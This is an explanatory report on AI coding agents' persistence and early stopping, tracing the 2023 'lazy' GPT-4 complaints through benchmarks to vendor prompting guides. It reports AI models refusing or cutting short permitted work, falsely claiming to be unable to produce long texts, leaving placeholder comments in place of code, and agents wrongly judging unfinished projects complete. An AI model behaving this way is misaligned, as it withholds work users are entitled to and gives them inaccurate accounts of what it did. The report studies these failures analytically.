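# From "lazy" chatbots to agents sold on running for hours: what the record shows about commercial pressure for persistence

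## How an AI agent's run ends

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a file editor, through a program that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results to it. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, write features and move old code to new systems. Persistence, the ability to keep working on a task despite its length, errors and setbacks, has become a selling point. Late in 2023, users of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo complained that the model was lazy and cut its work short. Two years later OpenAI reported, in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), that a new coding model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. Other announcements that year gave figures of 7 hours and more than 30 hours.

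One explanation for the change is commercial selection, in which buyers' choices and developers' release decisions make some model behaviours more common. Judging this explanation requires knowing what ends an agent's run, because the model's behaviour only partly determines how long a run lasts.

### How a single reply ends

A language model produces text one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The vocabulary includes a few markers that users never see, and some of these end the reply. *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta's documentation for its Llama models, describes an end-of-text token after which Llama 3 stops generating. It also describes an end-of-turn token, which marks the end of the model's response to the user's message, and a different marker for replies that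 call a tool and so leave the exchange open.

A model therefore stops by predicting the end marker, just as it predicts any other token. The marker has some probability at every point in the text, and both training and the preceding text can raise or lower it.

Software around the model can also cut a reply off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, lists the labels returned with each reply. They mark a natural end, a reply that reached the programmer's limit on output tokens, one that hit a stopping phrase the programmer chose, one that filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), one that ended in a tool call, and a refusal. A program can use the label to tell a finished answer from a truncated one, but a person looking at half a file often cannot, which makes complaints about unfinished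 work harder to interpret. Early stopping means ending a task before it is done when nothing outside the model forces it to end, so a reply that ran into an output limit does not count.

Even a natural end can depend on how a programmer formats the conversation. Anthropic documents cases in which Claude returns an empty reply of two or three tokens straight after receiving a tool's result. A common cause is a program that adds its own text after every result. The user then appears to write something after each tool call, and Claude continues the pattern by ending its turn. Resending the same conversation does not help. Anthropic recommends returning tool results without added text and, if the problem persists, adding a new message that asks the model to continue.

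### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model that runs its tools, feeds back the results and determines whether the loop continues. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. That last message may report the result or ask a question, and either way control returns to the user.

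A step is one model response and the tool action it triggers. A turn is everything an agent does between one human message and the moment it stops. Bolin uses "turn" this way and notes that one turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic uses "turn" to mean a single step in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The two companies' turn counts for the same piece of work can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds.

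Anthropic's documentation describes a short run in which the user asks Claude to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. Claude runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file. Next, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth response reports the fix in text and contains no tool call, so the loop ends. In this basic form, the harness does not verify the report. The loop would also have ended if Claude had sent a message with no tool call while the tests were still failing.

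Limits set in advance can end the loop sooner. The Agent SDK lets a programmer cap the number of steps or the amount of money a run may spend. In the example above, a cap of two steps would have stopped the run before Claude edited anything. A run can exceed its spending cap because the harness can count a response's cost only after the response arrives. The excess can include the cost of that response and whatever any helper agents spend in the meantime. With neither cap, the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that open-ended requests, such as "improve this codebase", can run for a long time. A person can also interrupt a run at any point, and technical failures such as an exhausted credit balance end runs too.

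The context window also limits how long a run can last. Each query to the model includes the earlier messages, tool calls and tool outputs, so the prompt grows with every step, and an agent that reads large files can fill the window quickly. The standard remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a summary when a session nears the limit, so that work can continue in a fresh window. According to Bolin, Codex users at first had to type a command to request compaction, but the harness now does it automatically past a set threshold. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max to work across several windows and says the model repeats the process until the task is complete.

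Compaction lets an agent continue past what was once a hard stop, but the agent loses some of its memory of the session. Anthropic cautions that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in a conversation, and it advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. After many compactions, an agent may be working from a less detailed version of the user's original request.

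### Harnesses that send the model back to work

In the basic loop, a message without a tool call ends the turn. A stop hook is a script that the harness runs when the model tries to end its turn, and it can make the model continue. According to Anthropic's documentation, a stop hook in Claude Code can block the ending and give Claude a reason to keep working, such as an instruction to run the test suite first. The hook does not run when a user has interrupted. To prevent endless loops, Claude Code by default lets stop hooks continue a turn eight times in a row and then ends it. The count resets whenever Claude calls a tool, so the cap stops a model that keeps replying without acting, but not one that does a little more work after each block. Users can raise the cap.

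Claude Code offers the same mechanism through a command called /goal. The user types a condition, for example that all tests in a folder pass, and each time Claude tries to finish, a second, smaller model checks whether the condition holds. If it does not, Claude starts again with the checker's reason as guidance. The run ends when the checker returns "met" or "impossible", the user clears the goal, or an error occurs that the user has to fix. Claude Code also returns control to the user if Claude answers the checker several times in a row without using a tool. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude's ordinary behaviour, in which the model doing the work also determines when the work is done.

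The smaller model checks only the conversation and does not run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that can be confirmed from Claude's own output, such as a test command that finishes without errors. For users who want to limit the length of the run, it suggests adding a clause like "or stop after 20 turns".

### What "worked for 30 hours" can mean

Run length is the clock time an agent works without human input. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic measures it in Claude Code as the time between when Claude starts working and when it stops, whether because it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted it. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Better systems can produce shorter runs, because a more capable model may do the same work faster and an agent that divides its work among parallel helpers finishes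 sooner. Run length also differs from the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR that expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled human would need.

A run can be long because the model is unlikely to send a final message at any given step, because a harness restarts the model each time it stops, or because individual steps are slow. Steps take longer when the user raises the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. OpenAI introduced an "extra high" level with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max for tasks where waiting does not matter, but still recommended the medium level for most work. Tools also take time. If a command is still running in the background when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the /goal check and waits 30 minutes before prompting Claude to see whether the command is stuck. Run time measured from the user's request includes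 this wait, although the model may be generating nothing.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers that describe no real model, that an agent takes one step a minute and that the model has a 1% chance of ending the run at each step. The average run is then 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 steps, or an hour and forty minutes. The chance of getting through *n* steps without stopping is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of stopping at each step. A 30-hour run is 1,800 steps, so the agent has about a one in 70 million chance of completing it. For an even chance, (1 − *p*)¹⁸⁰⁰ must equal 0.5, so *p* must be about 0.04%, some 26 times lower than 1%.

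Changing the harness can have the same effect with the original model. At a 1% chance of stopping per step, the model would try to finish about 18 times in 1,800 steps, and a harness that restarted it every time would keep it running for 30 hours. Restarting it on 96 of every 100 attempts would give it roughly even odds of lasting that long. Slower steps help just as much. If each step takes half an hour, because of long thinking or a slow test suite, 30 hours contains only 60 steps, and the original model completes them more often than not.

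| Time per step | Steps in 30 hours | Model's chance of stopping per step | Harness at each stop | Chance of running 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,800 | 1% | ends the run | about 1 in 70 million |
| 1 minute | 1,800 | 0.04% | ends the run | about 49% |
| 1 minute | 1,800 | 1% | restarts the model 96% of the time | about 49% |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 1% | ends the run | about 55% |

Only the agent in the second row has a more persistent model than the agent in the first row. Someone who knew only how long each agent ran could not tell the last three apart.

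An advertised run length also depends on which run the developer chooses to report. If an agent has a 0.2% chance of stopping at each step and takes one step a minute, its average run lasts a little over eight hours, but about one run in 37 lasts at least 30 hours. A developer who started a hundred such runs could expect two or three to last that long, and could truthfully advertise the longest.

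In practice, an agent's chance of stopping varies from step to step. It is presumably low while a task has obvious parts left to do and jumps once the tests pass. An agent asked to replace every use of an old programming interface with a new one can run for hundreds of steps because each step leaves visible work to do, whereas the same model might finish a vague request to tidy up a file in five. Comparing the persistence of two models therefore means little unless they had the same task, harness and effort setting.

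### Satisficers and maximizers

A satisficer stops at a result that is good enough. A maximizer continues while any improvement remains possible.

Run length alone does not distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer. A satisficer asked to make a large program pass 5,000 tests may need 30 hours to get there and then stop at once. A maximizer given a small job may hit a spending cap after twenty minutes or run out of improvements it can find. The two differ in whether they keep working once they have an acceptable result, and the moment they reached that result can't be determined from a total in hours. A low chance of stopping doesn't make an agent a maximizer either. The imaginary agent that stops at 0.04% of its steps does so regardless of the state of its work, so it may quit before the result is good enough or continue long after the result has stopped improving.

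## The "lazy" GPT-4 complaints of 2023 and the tests that followed

### The complaints and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, at its first developer conference. Before the end of the month, ChatGPT users were complaining that the chatbot no longer finished what they asked for. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that when the startup founder Matthew Wensing asked GPT-4 for a list of upcoming calendar dates, it first suggested that he use another tool. When he asked for roughly 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples that he could use as a template for the rest. Wensing concluded that GPT had "gotten more resistant to doing tedious work".

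Other users met the same behaviour on other tasks. Jeffrey describes one in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* who asked ChatGPT to fill in a CSV file, a plain-text table, with a long list of products. ChatGPT entered one product, replied that extracting all of them "would be quite lengthy" and suggested that the user fill in the rest. Programmers received functions with comments such as "implement method here" in place of code. Griffin reported in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (2023) that some replies told users they were perfectly able to do the work themselves.

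Users could often get a full result by splitting a job into smaller requests, but each extra request used up part of their message allowance. ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month subscription, allowed 50 messages every three hours, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*.

OpenAI answered on 8 December through ChatGPT's official X account, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reprinted. It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix. In a second post, it said that the model had not changed by itself since then. It added that differences in behaviour could be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. The next day OpenAI said that it puts new models through offline evaluations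 and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, before deciding whether the new one is an improvement.

These posts ruled out a change after 11 November, but the cause could still have been GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced on 6 November. SlashGear notes that OpenAI had not explicitly said it was moving ChatGPT to the new model, but considers the switch the most reasonable explanation. If that is right, many users were comparing two different models without knowing it.

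On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview, an updated GPT-4 Turbo for programmers whose software sends requests to its models through an API. OpenAI said in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that the update completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was meant to reduce cases of "laziness". It gave no detail about what it had fixed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5*. By then more than 70% of requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Ten days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an update to ChatGPT itself. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, reports his post, which promised an improvement but included no measurement of it.

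### What the complaints could show

Users objected that GPT-4 left them to do work they had paid for. A programmer who asks for a function and gets a comment instead still has to write the function, and someone who needs a table of several hundred products gets almost nothing from a table of one.

The complaints also affected what OpenAI sold. Seven weeks after acknowledging them, the company released a model that it said would reduce the problem, using the complainers' own word in the announcement. Earlier in 2023, some users had said that a new version of GPT-4 performed worse than the March original. OpenAI responded by keeping the original available until at least the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. Both are small examples of commercial selection, since customers' objections influenced which models stayed on offer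 and what the next one was supposed to do better.

Complaints cannot establish how often the behaviour occurred. People post screenshots when a table comes back with one row, but not when it comes back complete, and press coverage encourages others to look for examples. No one had counted unfinished answers from the previous model, so there was no baseline. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that his "anecdotal testing" suggested that GPT-4 might have become lazy. Informal evidence could support little more than that. The same limits apply to the complaints from Claude Code users in 2026.

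Other users complained that ChatGPT wrote too much. Nagpaul quotes Reddit users who asked for a short summary and got an essay, including one who asked for three or four sentences at most and got a paragraph of ten. A model that often misses the requested length will annoy some people by stopping early and others by going on too long, and "lazy" describes only the first problem.

A screenshot is also weak evidence of the cause. Users could not see which version of the model had answered them or what instructions OpenAI had placed before their message. They could tell that the model was still able to do the work, because rephrasing the request sometimes produced it. The complaints of late 2023 were mostly about the model's behaviour rather than its capability. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that a model may have an ability and still not display it in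 response to a particular prompt.

### A benchmark for lazy coding

The most useful measurement from the period came from Paul Gauthier, who develops aider, an open-source program for editing code by chatting with a model. Aider already had a benchmark of 133 short Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only the two or three that involved the most code and some refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). So Gauthier built a second benchmark to provoke laziness, which he describes in aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

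He wrote a script that searched nine popular open-source Python projects for large files containing a class (a bundle of related functions) with a long function that could move out of the class without rewriting. It found 89 such files. In each task, the model has to turn the function into a stand-alone one with the same name and update the places that call it. This is little more than cut and paste, but a complete answer means writing out the whole function again, and the model can skip dozens of lines by writing a comment like "…include original method body…" instead.

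An automatic check then tests whether the file is still valid Python, the function exists outside the class, the function is about as large as the original, and the class has shrunk by about the same amount. A function with a placeholder for a body fails the size test. Gauthier says these are basic sanity checks and do not prove that the refactoring is correct.

He compared two ways for the model to submit its changes. With search/replace blocks, the model quotes the passage it wants to change and then writes the new version. With unified diffs, it puts a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each new one, the format that programmers' version-control software uses to display changes.

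| Model | Edit format | Tasks passed | Tasks with "lazy comments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | search/replace blocks | 26% | no figure |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | unified diffs | 59% | no figure |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | search/replace blocks | 20% | 12 of 89 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | unified diffs | 61% | 4 of 89 |

The new format tripled GPT-4 Turbo's score with no change to the model. Gauthier argues that asking for diffs makes the model less likely to leave informal instructions in comments, because a program usually reads a diff, whereas a person reads a chat message. He did not test this explanation separately.

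However, the score measures more than laziness. At 20%, GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 of the 89 tasks, but it left lazy comments on only 12. So at least 59 failures had another cause, such as edits that aider could not apply or code that the model dropped without a comment. Aider also repairs slightly faulty diffs, and when Gauthier switched this feature off, editing errors on the older set of exercises rose ninefold. The jump from 20% to 61% therefore reflects both more complete code and edits that fitted the file better. The title's claim that GPT-4 Turbo became three times less lazy is based on the fall from 12 tasks to 4.

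The results for the June model partly support users' view that the older GPT-4 was better at this kind of work. Its context window was too small for 28% of the files, so it could not have scored above 72%. With unified diffs, it passed about 82% of the tasks whose files fit, while GPT-4 Turbo passed 61% of all tasks. This comparison is biased toward the older model because only the smaller files fit.

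Gauthier also tested remedies that users were sharing. One prompt told the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatized by truncated code. It lowered the score with both edit formats. Prompts about being tireless and diligent, an early form of the persistence instructions that developers later wrote for their agents, had far less effect than switching to diffs. According to CIO Dive, another user had found that promising a tip produced longer replies, but a longer reply can still leave out the code.

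When OpenAI released the January model, Gauthier reran the benchmark. In aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, he reports that the new model did better than the November one with search/replace blocks and worse with unified diffs. The November model with unified diffs remained the best combination. OpenAI's update may well have helped the people complaining, since few of them were asking for diffs, but it was worse for programmers who were already using unified diffs to get around the problem.

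GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, released in April 2024, two months after Altman's post, did worse still, passing only 34% of the long, tedious refactoring tasks. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) calls it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a significant margin. On the 133 short exercises it scored 62%, against 63% to 66% for the other GPT-4 models, a gap that Gauthier considers likely to be noise. Aider kept the November model as its default.

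### Proposed explanations

Many users suspected that OpenAI had shortened GPT-4's answers on purpose to save money. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and in mid-November OpenAI had paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. Matsakis observed that a lazier chatbot would save the company money and reduce the load on its systems, but she found no evidence that OpenAI had done this deliberately.

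The suspicion also makes more sense for subscribers than for API customers. A subscriber pays the same each month however long the answers are, so shorter answers save OpenAI money. API customers pay by the token, so shorter answers bring in less revenue, yet Gauthier found the same behaviour in the API version. A company short of computing power might accept the lower revenue, but OpenAI's public promise to fix the problem would then be hard to explain.

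Cost could also have played an indirect part. The Decoder mentions a hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo, meaning it had trained a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one, and that some knowledge had been lost in the process. People proposed this to explain why GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer coding problems on its first attempt, and it does not directly explain why a model would write one row of a table and stop. The Decoder cites no evidence for it beyond the benchmark results.

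**Side effects of training.** OpenAI explained the complaints by saying that "training chat models is not a clean industrial process". In posts quoted by CIO Dive, the company said that separate training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style, refusal behaviour and performance on evaluations. Will Depue, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company was working on "a recent laziness issue" and a problem with models refusing too much, and he attributed such problems to serving so many uses at once. Matsakis reports that two employees also attributed at least some of the complaints to a known software bug.

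There was a precedent for unplanned changes of this kind. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow prompts to reason step by step. The June version also made more formatting mistakes in code. AI as Normal Technology argued that many readers had misread the paper as showing that GPT-4 had become less capable, and it questioned some of the methods. The paper still shows that the service's behaviour could change substantially within three months. It predates GPT-4 Turbo, so it is not evidence of what happened in November.

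OpenAI's tests could also miss a small side effect that still annoys people with long tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of substituting a comment for the code each time it begins a new function. It will complete 95% of answers that need five functions and 60% of those that need 50. If a training run raises the chance to 2%, the completion rate falls only to 90% for the short answers but to 36% for the long ones. An A/B test dominated by short requests would barely show the difference. Gauthier's two benchmarks have a similar gap, with laziness on about 2% of the short exercises and lazy comments on 13% of the refactoring tasks, although he had chosen the refactoring tasks because they provoked it. This would also explain why OpenAI spoke of a subset of prompts.

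**Output limits.** In mid-2024 most models could return only about 4,000 tokens in a single reply. aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept hitting this limit, which cut off its code. Gauthier changed aider to let the model continue over several replies and then join them together. Sonnet's score on the refactoring benchmark rose from 55.1% to 64.0%, again with no change to the model.

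A limit of this kind cuts a reply off partway through, so it does not explain the complaints of 2023. Wensing and the Reddit user with the CSV file received replies that ended normally, with an explanation or an offer of a template. The placeholders in the code appeared in the middle of replies that then continued.

Sonnet had the opposite problem. It would often retype nearly an entire file to make a few scattered changes, so Gauthier added instructions to discourage this. Within eight months of GPT-4 Turbo's release, he had gone from trying to get complete code out of one model to trying to make another write less. Users liked Sonnet's thoroughness. One who tried the new version of aider wrote that it beat rival tools "hands down" and that they were going to cancel two subscriptions. Aider chose which comments to publish, so this is an anecdote, but it is direct testimony that thoroughness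 can affect which tools a customer pays for.

**The "winter break" hypothesis** was that the model had learned from its training data that people do less in December. ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden text that comes before the user's message, includes the current date. If people write shorter or less detailed text in December, a model that sees a December date might do the same.

On 11 December Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, reported a test of the idea. According to his post, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his own blog, he sent GPT-4 Turbo the same coding request through the API with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December. He collected 477 replies to each version. The May replies averaged 4,298 characters and the December replies 4,086, a difference of about 5%. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference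 this large, gave a probability below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, or less than one in four million.

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, disputed the result. According to van der Watt's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023), Arawjo pointed out that the t-test assumes a normal distribution, which the reply lengths do not follow. He used a test suited to data that are not normally distributed and found no significant difference. SlashGear adds that he could not reproduce Lynch's result and thought the gap too small for users to notice. Jeffrey, however, says that someone had reproduced it independently, but does not say who.

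The failure to reproduce the result is a stronger part of Arawjo's case than the objection about the distribution, since a t-test on 477 replies per group handles uneven data reasonably well. Lynch also used a single prompt, so even a real effect might have been specific to that prompt. Matei Zaharia, who had worked on the study of GPT-4's changes between March and June, told CIO Dive that December text in the training data might conceivably be less detailed, but that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance".

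Even if the difference between the two months is statistically significant, its size is a problem for the hypothesis. Lynch's figures imply that the length of replies to the same prompt had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters, about three times the gap between the months. If the lengths were roughly normal, a random December reply would have been longer than a random May reply about four times in ten. Users would be unlikely to notice that in ordinary use, and a 5% shortening does not explain why a table of products would be cut to a single row.

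Later work has confirmed that the date in a system prompt can affect a model, though not in the way the winter-break idea predicts. In *Dating the Model* (2026), researchers put multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.1 every day from 3 to 9 December 2025, while OpenAI's servers inserted the date. Accuracy on one set of questions varied by up to 4% from day to day, but the study measured correct answers, not length. Small technical changes can have similar effects. In a pilot for *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), upgrading the software that ran a small model changed 10 of 32 replies, even though the prompts and dates stayed the same. Lynch and Arawjo both tested a model on OpenAI's servers, where they could not control such changes.

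### Later tests of long answers

Two studies from 2025 asked models directly for long answers and measured what came back. The larger, *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including open questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing, with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). The resulting 10,800 requests were put to 26 models, including GPT-4o but not its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo.

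For requests that named an exact length, the researchers calculated the deviation *d*, the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. An answer that is too short scores 100 × e^(5*d*), and one that is too long scores 100 × e^(−2*d*). If the user asked for 1,000 words, an 800-word answer therefore scores 37 and a 1,200-word answer scores 67. They penalized short answers more heavily because a user can delete extra text.

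Most models managed short lengths but failed at long ones. Averaged across all lengths, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4, and GPT-4o scored 49.1. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40.

Zhang and colleagues found two kinds of failure in the long answers. Some models seemed unable to produce text of the required length. In other cases, models used what the researchers call "lazy strategies", such as ending the answer prematurely, refusing the request, or falsely claiming to be unable to do it. These became much more common when the requested length exceeded 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they appeared in more than 10% of answers on average. This is the closest figure in the literature to a rate for the behaviour that users had complained about. But few people ask a chatbot for about 16 pages of text, so it is weak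 evidence of how often a ChatGPT user would have met the behaviour in 2023.

Output limits explained only some of the failures. In another test, the researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or as many as the model's stated maximum allowed. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target even in the longest tenth of their answers. Among the models that fell short, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models were limited by a low maximum. The rest stopped well before theirs, which this report calls early stopping.

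One possible reason is that the models do not keep accurate track of how much they have written. When the researchers asked them to state the word count at the end of an answer, models that had fallen short of a long target tended to overestimate. One of them, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the length the user had requested, regardless of how much it had written. Such a model may stop because its text so far resembles a complete answer, and the user sees the result as laziness.

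Training on long texts helped with very long requests. Two models adapted for long writing, both called LongWriter, scored 22 and 32 points higher than the models they were based on when asked for 8,192 words. But across all lengths, their answers deviated more from the requested length on average than before. For the version based on Llama, the average deviation rose from 70% to 102%. An answer cannot fall short by more than 100%, so some answers must have been far too long. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Some of the behaviour therefore originates in pre-training, the first stage, and not only in attempts to make the model safe or concise.

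A much smaller study, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025), appeared that December. It gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model three demanding prompts: a multi-part question about quantum mechanics, a request for eight to ten challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a 1,000-word essay. The models answered in two modes, the first with no added instructions and the second with an instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible and a setting that allowed more randomness in word choice.

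Asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words in the ordinary mode and 988 in the "detailed" mode, while DeepSeek wrote 130 and 712. GPT-4o gave only five challenges when asked for at least eight, and both models left Bell's inequality out of their answers about quantum mechanics although the prompt had asked for it. The extra instruction did not always help. GPT-4o's "detailed" answer to the alignment question was 269 words long, compared with 299 for its ordinary one.

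Three prompts are too few to support Ma and Liu's conclusion that laziness is "pervasive". They report one word count for each combination of model, prompt and mode, so the variation between attempts is unknown. They say they tested three models but give results for only two in this experiment. The second mode changed both the instruction and the randomness, so their effects can't be separated. The essay result does show that GPT-4o could write 988 words on the subject but wrote only a third as many in the first mode.

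Ma and Liu suggest that the cause is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. If raters marked down long-winded answers, the model may have learned to give short ones even when a user asked for length. Ma and Liu did not test this, and they acknowledge that such training has also made models too verbose.

Some of what they measured may be missed instructions rather than early stopping. If a model followed each instruction correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all ten in a request only 35% of the time. Ma and Liu cite Harada and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4o followed all ten about 15% of the time. The success rate doubled when the researchers had the model check its answer against the list and correct what it had missed.

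## How developers say they made models keep working

Developers can reduce early stopping by changing the model's instructions, the harness that runs it, or the model itself through training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish example instructions and harness designs for customers to copy, so outsiders can examine both closely. To learn about training, outsiders depend on what the companies disclose.

### Persistence prompts

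Chat models usually answer once and then wait for the user. To change this in GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends including three reminders in every agent's instructions. The persistence reminder tells the model that it is an agent, that it should "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", and that it should end its turn only when it is sure it has solved the problem. The tool-calling reminder tells it to read files instead of guessing what is in them. The planning reminder, which is optional, tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result afterwards.

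OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". The benchmark has 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, and the model has to fix the code so that hidden tests pass. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's best set-up. OpenAI does not make clear whether the gain is in percentage points or proportional. If the 55% includes the whole gain, the model would have scored about 35% without the reminders on the first reading and about 46% on the second.

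The persistence reminder's share of the gain is unknown. OpenAI reports a 4% increase from prompting the model to plan, but subtracting it would give the combined effect of the other two reminders only if the effects added up. The tool-calling reminder could also raise the score without making the model more persistent, since a model that reads the right file is more likely to fix the bug.

OpenAI also published the full prompt behind its highest score. It instructs the model, when announcing a tool call, to "ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn". A model that writes "I will now run the tests" without making the call ends its turn by accident. The guide includes a sample run in which the user's bug report is little more than the word "Typerror". GPT-4.1 replies that this is too vague to start debugging, lists what it needs to find out, and in the same response calls a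 tool to list the project's files. Without that call, the model's turn would have ended and the user would have had to take the next step.

Other lines make sense on a benchmark but are riskier elsewhere. The prompt tells the model that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet and forbids it to end its turn before solving it. Every SWE-bench task has a known solution, but a user's request may not. The prompt also asks for a "perfect" solution and tells the model to keep refining after the visible tests pass. This is closer to an instruction to maximize than to satisfice, because the model has no way to check that its work is perfect.

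### Prompts for less persistence

OpenAI published prompts for making GPT-5 act more or less independently. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* calls the balance between acting and waiting for guidance "agentic eagerness". Customers who want more eagerness can use a longer persistence prompt, which tells the model never to hand work back because it is uncertain, but to choose the most reasonable assumption, continue, and document the assumption for the user afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* recommends such instructions because GPT-5 can be "overly deferential" when customers want it to keep working.

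Customers who want GPT-5 to be less eager can lower its reasoning effort, which also affects how readily it calls tools. They can also tell it to stop searching when, for example, about 70% of the top results point to the same part of the code, or limit it to two tool calls. OpenAI advises customers who set such limits to also let the model proceed with an answer that may not be fully correct.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, tested GPT-5 before its release and adjusted its instructions to the model. GPT-5 occasionally interrupted longer tasks to ask the user for clarification or next steps, so Cursor told it that it should almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan, and explained that users could reject any change afterwards. But an older instruction to be thorough when gathering information, which earlier models had needed, made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks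 when it already knew enough. Cursor softened the wording, and OpenAI reports that the model then made better decisions about when to search.

Cursor's reason for discouraging questions holds only if the user can undo the result. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between tools, saying that a shopping agent should check with the user about a payment if it is even slightly uncertain, but about a search only if it is very uncertain. A blanket instruction never to stop when uncertain removes this distinction unless the developer adds it back.

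Early stopping returned with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (13 November 2025) warns that GPT-5.1 may end long tasks before it reaches a complete solution. OpenAI says the model uses far fewer tokens than GPT-5 on easy requests but is sometimes so concise that its answers are incomplete. The remedy was again a prompt, which tells the model to carry a change through to testing and to be "extremely biased for action". If the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, it should also do x. This saves the user a second message but treats a question as permission to act.

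OpenAI also suggests giving GPT-5.1 a planning tool where it lists the parts of its task. Before ending its turn, the model must mark each item as complete, or cancel or defer it with a reason. The model can still stop early, but the user can see what it left out.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that shorter prompts describing the desired outcome usually work better than long lists of steps. It also recommends limits on searching and checks on the result. A customer who kept using the GPT-4.1 prompt unchanged would be giving the newer model instructions written for one that behaves differently.

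### Progress files and fresh sessions

Telling a model to finish the job does not help if it cannot determine what is left to do. Anthropic's 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes this problem in building whole applications over many context windows. Each new session starts with no memory of the previous one. Anthropic compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and no one knows what happened on the shift before.

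Claude failed in two ways on projects that spanned several sessions. It tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, leaving the next session to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would find some features already built and conclude that the work was finished. Anthropic gives Opus 4.5, its frontier coding model at the time, as an example of a model that falls short on such projects, even in a harness that compacts the history and runs the model in a loop.

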